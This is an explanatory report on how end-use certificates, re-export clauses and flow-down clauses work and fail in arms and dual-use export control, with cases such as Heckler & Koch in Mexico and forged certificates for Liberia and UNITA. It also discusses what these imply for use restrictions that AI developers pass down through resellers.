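# End-use certificates and re-export clauses in export control: how reliable they are, and what they imply for use restrictions passed down with AI models

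## What are end-use certificates and re-export clauses?

An end-use certificate is a signed document in which the foreign recipient of exported goods, or the recipient's government, states who will use the goods and for what. Governments ask for one before they allow weapons and other sensitive goods to be exported. A re-export clause is a promise not to send the goods on to another country or person without permission from the original exporter or its government. It is usually part of the same document. The exporting government gets these promises in advance because it has little control over the goods once they are abroad.

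Officials also call end-use certificates end-user certificates, end-user statements or end-user undertakings. Wood and Danssaert (2011), in *Study on the Development of a Framework for Improving End-Use and End-User...*, written for the United Nations, found that states often use such terms interchangeably. They thought it worth distinguishing documents issued by a government from those issued by a private buyer.

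### One machine and its papers

Suppose a Danish firm sells a milling machine to a distributor in Istanbul, which resells it to a pump factory in Izmir. The machine can cut both pump housings and missile parts, so it is a dual-use good, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. The factory is the end user, the person or body that will finally use the goods. The distributor is an intermediary, as is any broker, reseller or carrier between the exporter and the end user.

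The Danish firm first applies to the Danish Business Authority for an export licence, which is government permission for a particular export, often with conditions. In many countries, the licensing office won't issue a licence until it has the recipient's assurance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Introduction to End User/End Use Controls for Exports of Military-List Equipment* (2014). The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of some forty states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. The firm therefore needs a signed assurance from the receiving factory, which it may never have dealt with, before it can ship anything.

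The form for that signature is the Danish Business Authority's two-page *End-Use Certificate for Dual-Use Items* (2024). It has boxes for the exporter, the buyer (here the distributor), any agent or broker, the end user and the country of final destination. Further boxes cover the machine, the order number, the specific purpose and, if it differs from the end user's address, where the machine will be located. Someone at the factory signs by hand, because the authority does not accept digital signatures, and adds the company stamp. In the re-export clause, the last sentence above the signature, the factory promises not to re-export the machine to third countries without the authority's consent.

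Licensing officials treat the certificate as one piece of evidence among several. BAFA, the German licensing office, tells exporters in its guide *Endverbleibsdokumente* that the certificate must be consistent with the rest of the application, and that they can use their own knowledge of the customer to judge whether what it says is plausible. If something looks odd, officials can also investigate the foreign buyer before they decide, which is called a pre-licence check.

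Once the firm has its licence, the machine moves under a different set of papers: an export declaration for customs, an invoice, and a transport contract naming the consignee, the party to which the carrier must deliver. The contract may well name the distributor and not mention the factory. If no ship sails direct, the carrier may unload the machine in a third country and put it on another vessel, which is called transshipment. This is lawful, and Wood and Danssaert attribute most of it to cost, since small cargoes travel more cheaply on scheduled services. Smugglers also like it because it hides where a cargo is going. Diversion occurs when the machine ends up with a user, in a place or being used for a purpose that nobody authorised.

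The last document is proof of delivery, if the exporting government has asked for it. This is usually a delivery verification certificate, in which the authorities of the end user's country confirm that the shipment arrived. The exporting government may also send officials to the factory to see the machine, which is called a post-shipment verification. Pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications are together called end-use checks. American agencies call a result unfavourable when a check finds signs of a breach or, in the State Department's usage, other grounds for distrust, such as a refusal to cooperate. The Commerce Department calls a result unverified when its officials could not complete the check, for example because they could not find the user or the user refused them access.

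Other countries arrange the same steps differently. In Germany, BAFA's *Bekanntmachung über Endverbleibsdokumente* (2024) covers end-use documents for goods other than arms. The exporter uploads a digital copy of the certificate, keeps the original or the copy for at least five years, and is responsible for its authenticity. BAFA normally does not require a certificate for goods that are on the Wassenaar part of the EU's dual-use list and worth less than €10,000, but this exemption does not cover software or technology. Exporters shipping under a general licence also do not file a certificate, because they have no application to attach it to.

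### Three different promises

By signing, the factory makes three promises that people often treat as one: to let only the named user operate the machine, to use it only for the stated purpose, and not to pass it on. A buyer can break any one of these without breaking the others. If the factory keeps the machine but uses it for missile work, only the purpose changes. If it sells the machine to another pump maker across the street, the user changes but the purpose does not, and the sale does not break the Danish re-export clause, which covers only third countries. If it ships the machine to its own new plant in Georgia to make the same pumps, it breaks the re-export clause, but the user and the purpose stay the same.

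The wording of the third promise varies. The British Department for Business and Trade's *End-user and Stockist undertaking form* (2025) contains a much narrower version than the Danish one. The buyer promises not to re-export, resell or transfer the items where it knows or suspects a link to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, or where the transfer would breach sanctions or an embargo. Under this form alone, a factory that had bought a British machine could sell it to a dealer in a third country without asking the British government, provided it knew or suspected no such link and the sale breached no sanctions or embargo, whereas a factory bound by the Danish form would have to ask first.

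German re-export clauses also vary in strictness. BAFA's standard certificate for dual-use goods requires the buyer to seek consent before re-exporting, but BAFA waives this requirement for most listed goods when they go to any of more than thirty countries, including the EU members, Japan and the United States. For goods that could be used for torture, the German form bans re-export, with no provision for consent.

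Components raise another difficulty because the buyer plans to build them into another product and sell it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2014 introduction describes a common solution, in which the exporting country accepts "integration" as the end use and leaves any onward export to the country that controls the finished product. The British form goes further. If the end user will build the items into a product for others, they must describe that product and name its final user.

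### Who signs

Who signs an end-use certificate depends on the buyer. Bromley and Griffiths (2010), in *End-User Certificates*, a study of the small-arms trade, explain that an exporter selling to a state body must usually produce a certificate from that government. For a sale to a company, the licensing office may accept the company's own certificate, or require an import licence or an import certificate. Domit, Stohl and colleagues (2025), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, reserve the word "certificate" for the official document and call the private one a "statement". If the defence ministry of the buyer's country countersigns a company's certificate, BAFA, Germany's export licensing office, treats it as official.

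For the pump factory, therefore, a certificate signed only by the company is normally enough. The exporting government relies on a promise that it cannot easily enforce against the company and that no other government backs.

A distributor that buys for stock is a more awkward signatory because it cannot yet name a customer. The Danish form has a tick-box for this case, with a promise that the distributor will sell only to bona fide civil customers, for civil use, in the named country. The British form has a separate section for such stockists. The Wassenaar states and the EU (in its rules on small arms) both count a firm that resells on its local market as the end user. Wood and Danssaert advise against treating such a dealer as the only end user, which is reasonable because the exporting government knows who the dealer is but not who will eventually use the goods. The eventual buyer has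 signed nothing, though the exporting country's law may still bind it.

### What a well-made certificate contains

Three bodies have each agreed a list of contents for end-use certificates. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum whose members include the United States and Russia, adopted *Standard Elements of End-User Certificates and Verification Procedures for SALW Exports* (2004), which covers small arms and light weapons (SALW). The Wassenaar Arrangement's *End-User Assurances Commonly Used* (2022), first adopted in 1999, is a non-binding list that separates essential elements from optional ones. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/38* (2021) sets out a list that is legally binding on EU member states.

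| Element | OSCE: small arms | Wassenaar Arrangement: arms and dual-use goods | Council of the European Union: small arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter and end user | Required | Essential | Required |
| Description of the goods | Required | Essential | Required |
| Intended use | Required | Essential | Required |
| Promise of no other use | Required | Essential where applicable | Required |
| Promise that only the end user will use the goods | Required | Optional | Limits on handing the goods over within the country |
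| Re-export clause | Required | Optional | Required |
| Certification by the end user's government | Required | Optional | If applicable |
| Signature and date | Required | Essential | Required |
| Confirmation of delivery | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Consent to an inspection on site | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The two stricter columns apply to rifles and mortars. A milling machine falls under only the Wassenaar column, where the re-export clause is optional. Denmark and Germany include one in their dual-use forms anyway, but Wood and Danssaert found that states seldom adopt the optional elements.

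The EU has tightened its rules. According to Wood and Danssaert, its 2009 guidance called for an end-use or re-export clause "where appropriate". Since the end of 2021, every certificate for small arms has had to ban re-export, limit it to listed countries, or require the exporting state's written approval. The exporting state may delegate this approval to the importing country. The same restriction must cover transfers within the importing country, which closes the gap that the pump maker across the street could have used.

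None of these lists shows whether a certificate is true. A forger can fill in every box, and an honest signatory can change its mind after delivery. This is why the EU decision describes certificates as no substitute for assessing the risk of each case before granting a licence.

### Where the papers came from

Governments were giving false assurances of this kind by the 1930s. During the Spanish Civil War, the Greek arms maker Prodromos Bodosakis-Athanasiadis supplied the Republic, which Germany was helping Franco to defeat, and bought much of his material in Germany. The historian Pelt describes the scheme in *The Greek Connection*, drawing on Bodosakis's own account. The Greek government officially assured Germany that the equipment was for the Greek army, which was in substance an end-use certificate. The shipments for Spain left Piraeus declared for Mexico, and the ships changed their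 names and papers at a deserted island. Mexican consulates supplied the false documents, according to the Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War's *The Greek arms trade in Spain*. Greece had banned the re-export of munitions in September 1936, as Inglis (2014) notes in a thesis on the trade. Bodosakis also told Franco's side where to find some of the ships, so that it could capture cargoes the Republic had already paid for. In May 1938 Hermann Göring stopped German arms exports to Greece and Mexico on suspicion of resale. Within a month Germany had a new arms agreement with Greece, which raised the share the Greeks paid in hard currency from 15 to 35 per cent. Germany needed the currency, and this seems to have mattered more to Göring than where the weapons went.

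The Cold War system involved the buyer's government. Western states set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to coordinate their policies on exports to the Soviet Union and other proscribed destinations, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). In the 1950s CoCom introduced the international import certificate. An importer had its own government validate the certificate and sent it to the supplier, whose government could then ask for a delivery verification once the goods had arrived. The American version, in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748* (2024), a Commerce Department rule, assures the exporter's government that the items will enter the United States and will leave again only as American export rules allow. Unlike the Danish re-export promise, this one relies on the importing state's controls, and nobody has to go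 back to the original exporter. The procedure could be quite loose. In CoCom's *Coordinating Committee Memorandum from the United States Delegation on the IC/DV Procedure*, the Americans reported accepting certificates that ran for six months and covered unlimited quantities. CoCom dissolved in 1994, but the American rule was still in force in August 2026. Germany asks for import certificates on certain dual-use goods bound for China and Turkey, so a German milling machine bound for Izmir might need one in addition to the factory's own certificate.

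### Flow-down clauses, safety arguments and AI

The Danish form also has a clause for buyers who receive technology, such as designs or know-how. The buyer must keep the technology confidential. It may supply goods it makes with the technology to another company only if that company accepts the same commitments as binding and is "known to be trustworthy and reliable". This is a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges a buyer to impose the same restriction on its own customers.

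AI developers use the same device. A developer publishes use restrictions, also called an acceptable-use policy, which set out what customers may not do with its model. Many of the people who use the model never deal with the developer. For example, a software company may build the model into a product and sell that product to a second company, which offers it to its own clients. The developer's terms reach those clients only if each firm in the chain passes them on.

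This matters when someone has to make a safety case for the arrangement, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Suppose a developer argues that it can safely sell a powerful model through resellers because every customer has agreed not to use it for weapons work. That argument depends partly on how often people the developer has never met keep such promises. Export control is a reasonable place to look for an answer, because governments have taken much the same promise from distant buyers for most of a century, and some send officials to check whether the buyers kept it. Those officials can inspect a milling machine at a known address, but an AI developer may have no equivalent way to check.

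## How is a buyer further down the chain legally bound?

A contract normally binds only the people who make it. If the Danish firm sells its milling machine to the distributor in Istanbul on condition that nobody passes it on, the distributor owes that duty to the Danish firm. The pump factory in Izmir, which buys from the distributor, owes nothing until it makes its own promise, and the end-use certificate is a way to get that promise. If the factory then goes bankrupt and a liquidator auctions the machine to a dealer who has never seen the certificate, the Danish firm has no contract under which to sue the dealer.

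Under the principle of privity of contract, a contract generally binds only the parties to it. The exceptions vary from country to country, but they mostly let an outsider claim a benefit under the contract and rarely impose a duty on one. This works well enough for ordinary trade, but it leaves a serious gap in export control, because the exporter's contract binds the customer it knows, while the danger often lies with a buyer two or three sales later. Governments try to close the gap with promises from other governments, laws that apply to the goods whoever holds them, and licences that make the exporter responsible for what it told the authorities.

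### Promises between governments

A government can promise more than a factory can, because it commands its own army and can punish people on its territory. The United States relies on this when it sells weapons directly to other states. Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, titled *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* in the U.S. Code, requires a buying country to agree first that it will not transfer the weapons to anyone except its own officers, employees or agents, that it will use them only for the purpose for which the United States supplied them, and that it will protect them about as well as the American government would. The President can consent to exceptions from the first two conditions.

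The buyer accepts these duties in a letter of offer and acceptance for each sale, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. For arms that the United States gives away, the U.S. Code's *Furnishing of defense articles or related training or other defense service* contains similar requirements, which countries accept in standing bilateral agreements.

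Under the Act, a country needs the President's consent to pass American missiles to another country, and the President may consent only if the United States would itself supply missiles to that country. For significant weapons, either the first country must also disable them for military use before handing them over, or the second must promise the United States in writing not to pass them on without consent. Because the new holder makes this promise directly to the United States, it avoids the privity problem. A country may transfer minor American components inside another country's weapons to NATO governments and a few other allies without asking, as long as it tells the United States within 30 days.

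A country that commits a "substantial violation" of its promises, measured by the quantity of arms or the gravity of the consequences, can lose the right to buy more. A substantial violation of any of the three duties ends American credits and loan guarantees. Only misuse, meaning use for an unauthorised purpose, also ends cash sales and the delivery of weapons already on order. A country that paid cash for rifles and gave them to a neighbour could therefore go on buying under this section, unless the gift also counted as misuse.

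The President and Congress make these decisions, not the courts. The President makes the finding of misuse and reports it to Congress, or Congress makes it by joint resolution. Even after a finding, the President can allow cash sales to continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security, although Congress can override that certificate. The country becomes eligible again when the President decides that the violation has ended and accepts the country's assurance that it will not happen again.

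Presidents have avoided formally finding that a buyer committed a substantial violation. As of March 2012, neither a president nor Congress had done so since the major revision of the law in 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the State Department reported only three violations to Congress and judged none of them substantial. Presidents have preferred to suspend deliveries, which they can do without proving a breach. After Israel used American aircraft to bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, the Reagan administration told Congress that Israel "may" have committed a substantial violation, and it held back 14 F-16s and two F-15s. It lifted the suspension in August and delivered all of them. In 1982, after Argentina used American equipment to occupy the Falkland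 Islands, the United States suspended some deliveries to it for about five months.

A suspension can still hurt an air force that depends on American spare parts, which gives the buyer a strong reason to stay on good terms with the United States. But the United States usually sells to countries it wants as allies, so it often has reasons not to impose the penalty.

Vague wording is another weakness. The Act permits use for "internal security" and "legitimate self-defense", but the Congressional Research Service notes that it defines neither term. GAO describes a case in which a foreign partner may have used an American aircraft for an unauthorised purpose, but State Department officials concluded that there was no violation because the letter of offer had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. Since November 1999, new agreements have also had to give the United States the right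 to verify credible reports of misuse, but this does not help much if the permitted use is unclear.

An agreement of this kind binds the buying state but not a soldier who steals a rifle or a militia that buys it from him, so the promise is reliable only to the extent that the state controls its own forces and territory. *Strengthening End Use/r Control Systems to Prevent Arms Diversion* (2017), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes meetings at which officials from Africa and the Caribbean stressed that agencies inside the importing state have to cooperate if it is to keep its assurances.

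### Law that follows the goods

If the milling machine came from Ohio instead of Denmark, American export law would apply to it in Izmir and would still apply after the auction. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extends the department's rules on dual-use goods to all items of American origin "wherever located". The dealer would break American law if it shipped the machine to Iran without the required American licence, whether or not it had signed anything.

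Not every resale of an item subject to the regulations needs a licence. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The regulations also cover transfers within one country, so a sale to the pump maker across the street can need American approval, even though the Danish re-export clause would not cover it.

The same regulations also cover some goods made in other countries. One test is the share of controlled American content. Suppose the Izmir factory builds a pump controller worth $1,000 that contains $200 worth of controlled American chips, a share of 20 per cent. For most destinations the threshold is 25 per cent, so the factory can usually export the controller without following American re-export rules. For a small group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea, the threshold is 10 per cent, so the rules apply to the same controller. Some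 products have no threshold. For example, a single American integrated circuit can bring certain chip-making machines under the rules if they are bound for Macau or for countries under an American arms embargo.

The foreign direct product rules can also subject a foreign-made item to American control, even if it contains no American parts. They apply if the item was made directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose key equipment came from such technology. A chip from an Asian factory may therefore need an American licence even though no part of it has ever been in the United States.

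A separate offence covers carriers, banks and repair companies that deal with an illegally resold item, even if they sold nothing themselves. BIS forbids anyone to buy, store, use, sell, transport, finance or service an item subject to the regulations if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* contains the statutory version. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported*, a rule about goods in Libya, expressly applies the same prohibition to a "non-U.S. Third Party". American law thus claims authority over, for example, a Turkish mechanic who services a machine that he knows someone diverted.

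Much depends on what counts as knowing, which the regulations have defined in the same way since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog. The definition includes both certainty and awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts. American anti-bribery law has used the same idea since 1988 against companies that pay bribes through agents and avoid asking where the money goes. In 2004 BIS proposed a stricter test based on what a reasonable person would have known, but the high-probability test remains.

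BIS also publishes guidance on this standard, telling companies to look for "red flags", which it describes as abnormal circumstances suggesting that an export may be going to an inappropriate user, use or destination. If a small pump factory orders a machine far more accurate than pump housings require and asks for delivery to a warehouse in another country, the seller should ask why. A seller who suspects the answer and avoids asking may be guilty even if it holds a signed end-use certificate. A buyer with no reason for suspicion does not commit this offence, but it must still obtain any required licence.

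A company that did not know the law has a weaker excuse than one that did not know the facts. *$1.5 million penalty for export violations*, a note by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a company that helped move nearly 900 items to a Chinese firm on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. The items were ordinary goods not on the American control list, and the transfer took place within one country. According to BIS, the company knew who would receive the items and that they were for building a chip factory, but had not realised that American controls applied to such a transfer. BIS still imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million.

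### Telling the buyer about the law

Export law is more effective if the later buyers it binds know about it, so American exporters must print a destination control statement on the commercial invoice when they ship goods on the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Destination control statement and other information furnished to consignees* prescribes the wording. The statement names the US government as the controlling authority and limits the goods to the country and users on the invoice. It also provides that the goods, even after being built into another product, "may not be resold, transferred, or otherwise disposed of" to anyone else without US approval, unless US law otherwise allows it. Exporters of certain items, including some advanced computing chips, must also put the item's control-list number on the invoice.

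The statement creates no contract and needs no signature. When BIS revised the requirement in 2016, it said the purpose was to alert parties abroad that American law applied and prohibited diversion. Someone who has received an invoice with the statement on it will find it harder to claim ignorance.

The warning can stop at the first buyer. The rule requires the exporter to provide it but does not require the Istanbul distributor to copy it onto its own invoice to the factory, so the auction dealer may never see it. The rule also covers only goods that leave in tangible form, so a company that sends software over the internet does not have to provide the warning. In both cases the underlying export law can still apply, but the recipient may not know about it.

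For the more sensitive military goods, classed as significant military equipment or classified items, the State Department also requires a signed nontransfer and use certificate, form DSP-83, before it will license an export, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The exporter, the foreign consignee and the foreign end user all sign. The two foreign parties promise not to re-export, resell or otherwise dispose of the equipment outside the named country, or to any other person, without the department's written approval. If the end user is a private company, the department may also require its government to sign.

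A DSP-83 makes the promise explicit and gives the government someone to hold to it. Under the regulations, a foreign holder still needs approval to re-export the equipment or change its user, even if it acquired the equipment after the original signatories. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also requires private agreements to produce significant military equipment abroad to include a clause that the foreign end user must complete a DSP-83 before any transfer. The government thus dictates terms to two private companies and obtains a direct promise from a third party.

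American agencies enforce these rules, and they have more power over a multinational with American customers than over a dealer who has no property in the United States and does not need American goods. BIS also states that complying with its regulations does not excuse anyone from foreign law, so a company may have to satisfy two governments at once. The EU's dual-use rules have no comparable general provision covering goods already abroad, which helps explain why Denmark and Germany rely so heavily on the signed certificate.

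### The Heckler & Koch case

An end-use certificate can carry little legal weight, as a German case showed after rifles from the arms maker Heckler & Koch reached the wrong Mexican police forces. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reviewed the case in BGH (2021). According to the judgment, the company began supplying the Mexican government with assault rifles and submachine guns in mid-2005. A purchasing office in the Mexican defence ministry bought the weapons and resold them to the country's states for their police.

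Each export needed approval from the German economics ministry under the War Weapons Control Act and from BAFA under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. The German Foreign Office expected human-rights violations in some Mexican states, so German officials wanted to know which states would get the weapons. An end-use certificate normally names only a country, but the Mexican authorities supplied certificates that named individual states. They also promised that the weapons would stay in Mexico and not be re-exported without German consent. The ministry and BAFA relied on these papers when they issued the licences.

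The lists of states on the certificates were false. People working for Heckler & Koch had prompted the Mexican authorities to leave out the states that worried the Foreign Office, regardless of where the weapons were really going. In January 2007, a team leader at the company and its sales agent planned to tell the Mexican side which states to name. Between May 2006 and June 2009, weapons and parts worth €3.73 million went to states deliberately left off the certificates. According to BGH (2024), a later judgment in the same case, 928 of the 1,000 rifles in two May 2006 shipments ended up in two states that the Foreign Office considered problematic.

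Those 1,000 rifles were exported under a licence for a contract that the Mexican buyer had already cancelled. The team leader had the company apply to BAFA for the licence anyway, using a certificate that named only acceptable states. The company then signed new contracts, with new certificates that named no states. The team leader kept these from the German authorities, who would not have approved an export on such vague terms.

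The weapons never left Mexico, so the promise not to re-export them was kept. The false part of the certificate concerned who would use them inside the country, and the licences did not include that part. BAFA's licences listed the end users as "various police units in Mexico". The economics ministry's licences incorporated the applicant's statement that the weapons would remain in Mexico, but did not mention any Mexican states.

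In February 2019 the Stuttgart Regional Court convicted two former Heckler & Koch employees, a sales manager and a clerk, of offences involving export licences obtained by deception. They received suspended sentences of 22 and 17 months, according to DW's *Heckler & Koch to pay for illegal arms sales to Mexico* (2021). The court also ordered €3.73 million confiscated from the company. It acquitted three former managing directors, partly because it did not regard the end-use certificates as part of the licences, according to the local newspaper NRWZ.

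The prosecutors appealed because they wanted the two employees convicted under the War Weapons Control Act too, on the theory that anyone who sent rifles to the omitted states had exported them without a licence. In March 2021 the Federal Court of Justice rejected this argument for two reasons.

The first reason concerned what the licences covered. A German court reads an official permit as its recipient would objectively have understood it, starting with the wording, and these licences named Mexico. The officials would not have approved the exports without the certificates attached to the applications, but the Stuttgart court had found that the certificates were a condition for getting the licence, not part of its content. The Federal Court saw no legal error in that finding, even though the employees knew how much the officials cared about the named states.

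The second reason was that, under German administrative law, a licence obtained with false information is unlawful but remains valid until the authorities withdraw it. The Foreign Trade and Payments Act makes an exception by treating an exporter who obtained a licence by deception as if it had none. The War Weapons Control Act contained no such provision, and the court held that only the legislature could add one, because the German constitution does not let judges extend a criminal offence beyond its text by analogy.

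The sales manager argued that he could not have obtained the licences by deception if the named states were not part of them. The court answered that the offence requires the states not to be part of the licence. If they had been written into it, shipping elsewhere would have been exporting without a licence. The deception offence exists for false statements that helped to get a licence but did not end up in it.

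Even that offence depends on an official having relied on the certificate. One charge concerned 370 rifles for which the economics ministry had received a false certificate. BAFA had issued its own licence automatically because the ministry had granted one, without seeing the certificate. The courts acquitted both employees on that charge because the certificate had not deceived BAFA.

*Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021), from the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), argues that the ruling exposed deadly gaps in German arms export controls. The criticism is fair for the War Weapons Control Act, but the judgment does not establish that certificates never count. The judges were reviewing one lower court's reading of particular licences. They left open whether the ministry could lawfully have limited the weapons to certain Mexican states if it had written that into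 the licence. The lesson for a licensing office is to put any assurance it cares about into the text of the licence, if the law allows it.

The company still lost its revenue. The Federal Court ruled that the state could confiscate it even if the company's directors had acted in good faith, and without deducting the cost of making the guns. In 2024 it upheld the confiscation of the last €690,699. German law let the court act against the exporter, but gave it no power over the Mexican police forces that had the rifles.

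### A clause with no state behind it

A purely private clause has to work without any of this machinery. The table compares it with the public devices.

| Device | Who owes the duty | Source of the duty | Who can enforce it | Is a later buyer who signed nothing bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise in a US arms agreement | The buying state | The agreement, under the Arms Export Control Act | The US President or Congress | Not by the agreement |
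| US re-export rules | Anyone who deals in the goods | American statute and regulations | American agencies and courts | Yes |
| Form DSP-83 | The foreign consignee and end user | Their signed promise, backed by US arms regulations | The US government | By the regulations, but not by the form |
| German export licence | The exporter | German export law | German authorities and courts | No |
| Private resale clause | The buyer who agreed to it | Contract law | Usually only the seller | No |

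A flow-down clause is meant to solve the problem in the last row, but it can fail even when the distributor passes it on, because the company with the right to sue may have little reason to. Suppose the distributor puts the clause in its contract with the factory, and the factory then sells the machine to a missile maker. The distributor can sue the factory, but it has been paid, has probably lost nothing, and may want to keep the customer. The Danish firm has good reason to sue, but it has no contract with the factory and no claim against the distributor, which passed the clause on as agreed.

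Careful drafting can help. Some legal systems allow a contract to give an outsider the right to enforce it, so the distributor's contract with the factory could let the Danish firm sue the factory directly. The firm could also require every end user to sign an agreement with it, as the State Department does with the DSP-83. Or it could set in advance a sum that the buyer must pay for a breach, or reserve the right to stop supplying parts and service. These measures work only if the machine's holder has agreed to them or still needs something from the firm, so they don't work against a dealer who buys the machine at auction without signing anything with the firm and can maintain it without help.

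Legislation can strengthen a private clause without turning it into public law. The EU, for example, obliges exporters of certain goods to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts, and a member state can punish an exporter that leaves the ban out. But the clause still binds the foreign buyer only as a contract. The use restrictions that AI developers pass down through resellers are also mostly private clauses, and usually no legislation backs them.

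A state can also investigate more widely than a seller and take more money from a violator. Prosecutors can search offices and question witnesses, while a seller generally has only the inspection rights in its contract, which apply only to its own customer. In the Mexican case, the German state took all the revenue from the illegal shipments without having to prove a financial loss. A seller suing over a broken resale clause would usually have to prove its own loss, but most of the harm from a machine that ends up in a missile factory falls on other people.

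## How do end-use certificates fail?

In the Heckler & Koch case, real officials signed genuine Mexican certificates that listed false recipients. Other certificates are entirely forged, and some are signed in good faith but are worthless a few years later. A check that catches one of these failures may miss another, so it matters at which stage a certificate fails.

Licensing officers can check a certificate in two ways before any goods leave. Authentication, as Domit and colleagues define it, means making sure that nobody has forged or tampered with the document, for example by checking the signatory, signature and stamp. Verification means finding out whether the contents are accurate and the stated end user is credible. Neither check can rule out a failure of performance, in which the certificate is genuine and accurate but the buyer breaks its word after delivery.

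| Failure | Is the document genuine? | Was the promise honest when signed? | Can a close reading of the certificate catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged certificate | No | The supposed signatory promised nothing | Sometimes |
| Corrupt or careless issue | Yes | No, or nobody checked | Sometimes |
| Front company | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Broken promise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disputed words | Yes | Yes, on the buyer's reading | Yes, because the vague wording is visible |
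| Loss or capture | Yes | Yes | No |

### Forged certificates

Between June and August 2002, six cargo planes landed in Liberia with more than 200 tons of rifles, grenades, missile launchers, mines and ammunition. The export papers listed Nigeria as the destination. The UN had imposed an arms embargo on Liberia in March 2001 because its government supported rebels in Sierra Leone. A Belgrade company called Temex had sold the weapons, most of which came from old Yugoslav army stocks.

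The smugglers used false end-user certificates and two sets of flight papers. According to UN News (2002), the cargo manifests and flight authorisation showed weapons bound for Nigeria, while requests to fly the same aircraft to Liberia described the load as drilling equipment for a diamond mine. An Associated Press report carried by Global Policy Forum adds that the forged documents named Nigeria's defence ministry as the recipient. Temex, the seller, claimed it had thought the deals were legal, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Says Liberia Illegally Importing Arms*. That is possible, since a good forgery can fool both the seller and the licensing office. But either could have called the Nigerian ministry, and the call would probably have exposed the fraud.

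Some forgeries are obvious to anyone who reads them. A Polish licensing officer once approved an arms sale on a certificate from the "People's Democratic Republic of Yemen", a state that had ceased to exist two years earlier, and the weapons went to Croatia. The case appears in *Who's Buying?*, a 2008 study of end-user certificates by the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva.

Others are much harder to spot. In July 2006, UN investigators monitoring the arms embargo on Côte d'Ivoire obtained a certificate for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 anti-tank rockets. It was dated 13 June 2005 and carried what looked like the signature of Burkina Faso's security minister. Domit and colleagues recount that the forger worked from a genuine certificate issued the same day and kept its reference number. The forgery named a Ukrainian company as the broker. The company's supposed director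 was a retired air force officer whose identity had apparently been stolen. Burkina Faso's government confirmed that the certificate was false, but the investigators could not say who was meant to get the ammunition. An officer who saw only the forgery might have found nothing wrong with it, but checking it against the ministry's files would have revealed the duplicate reference number.

Genuine certificates often look odd, so a licensing office that rejected every odd-looking one would reject genuine ones too. Togo and Burkina Faso wrote theirs as ordinary letters on headed paper, with no security features beyond a seal, a coat of arms and a signature, according to the UN Security Council's *Final Report of the Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions* (2000). Domit and colleagues describe a review of 75 certificates and similar documents, all linked to weapons that were later diverted.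 Only 35 clearly named the exporting company, and only 14 gave its full address. Nearly half of the end-user certificates had no unique reference number, and one authority had issued two documents five years apart with the same number. Domit and colleagues think such duplicates probably come from poor record-keeping, but they still help forgers, because errors in a forgery are harder to notice when genuine certificates contain errors too.

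Asking the supposed issuer is a better test. In October 1998, Bulgaria licensed the sale of 30 rockets from its defence ministry's stocks to an American company, Miltex, which had presented a certificate from Zambia's defence ministry. Bulgaria's foreign ministry looked into the certificate and found it was not authentic, according to the government's letter to the UN (UN Security Council, *Note verbale datée du 11 juillet 2000*, 2000). Bulgaria's envoy said his government blocked the sale, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

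### Genuine certificates from corrupt officials

Traffickers can buy a genuine certificate instead of forging one. The Small Arms Survey describes one from Rwanda, acquired in 2003 for $200. An authorised official had signed it on defence ministry letterhead but left the date, supplier, contract number and description of the goods blank. The buyer could fill these in later and photocopy the form to use it again. A certificate from Chad cost $2,000. Both prices come from a single observer's experience, so they are only a rough guide to the market.

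For a small fee, a corrupt official will sign an end-use certificate but will not defend it if the exporting country asks about it. For a much larger fee, sometimes a percentage of the deal, he will also assure the exporting country that the sale is legitimate. The Small Arms Survey considers this fuller service much rarer. A phone call exposes the first kind of certificate as easily as it exposes a forgery, but with the second kind it makes matters worse by falsely reassuring the licensing officer.

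The best-known buyer of such help was UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement. UN sanctions had banned arms sales to it since 1993. The United Nations (2000) reported that Zaire, Togo and Burkina Faso had been willing to give UNITA their end-user certificates and let its weapons pass through their territory. Zaire's help ended when President Mobutu fell in 1997. By then, Bulgarian companies were exporting arms on papers that named Togo.

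Bulgaria later gave UN monitors 18 Togolese certificates. Its companies had used nine of them, in full or in part, and it said the other nine went unused for lack of money. The weapons exported under the certificates in 1997 and 1998 included 20 anti-aircraft guns and 18 self-propelled guns. The monitors noticed at once that the certificates mixed French and English in the same text and that several had the same date. Bulgaria explained that the dates matched because several companies had taken part in the exports.

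The monitors then commissioned forensic tests, which showed that the certificates were forgeries, according to an account published by the University of Pennsylvania African Studies Center. Somebody had modelled them on one legitimate certificate, which Togo had issued as a favour to a senior UNITA arms buyer. The forgeries covered $14 million worth of exports.

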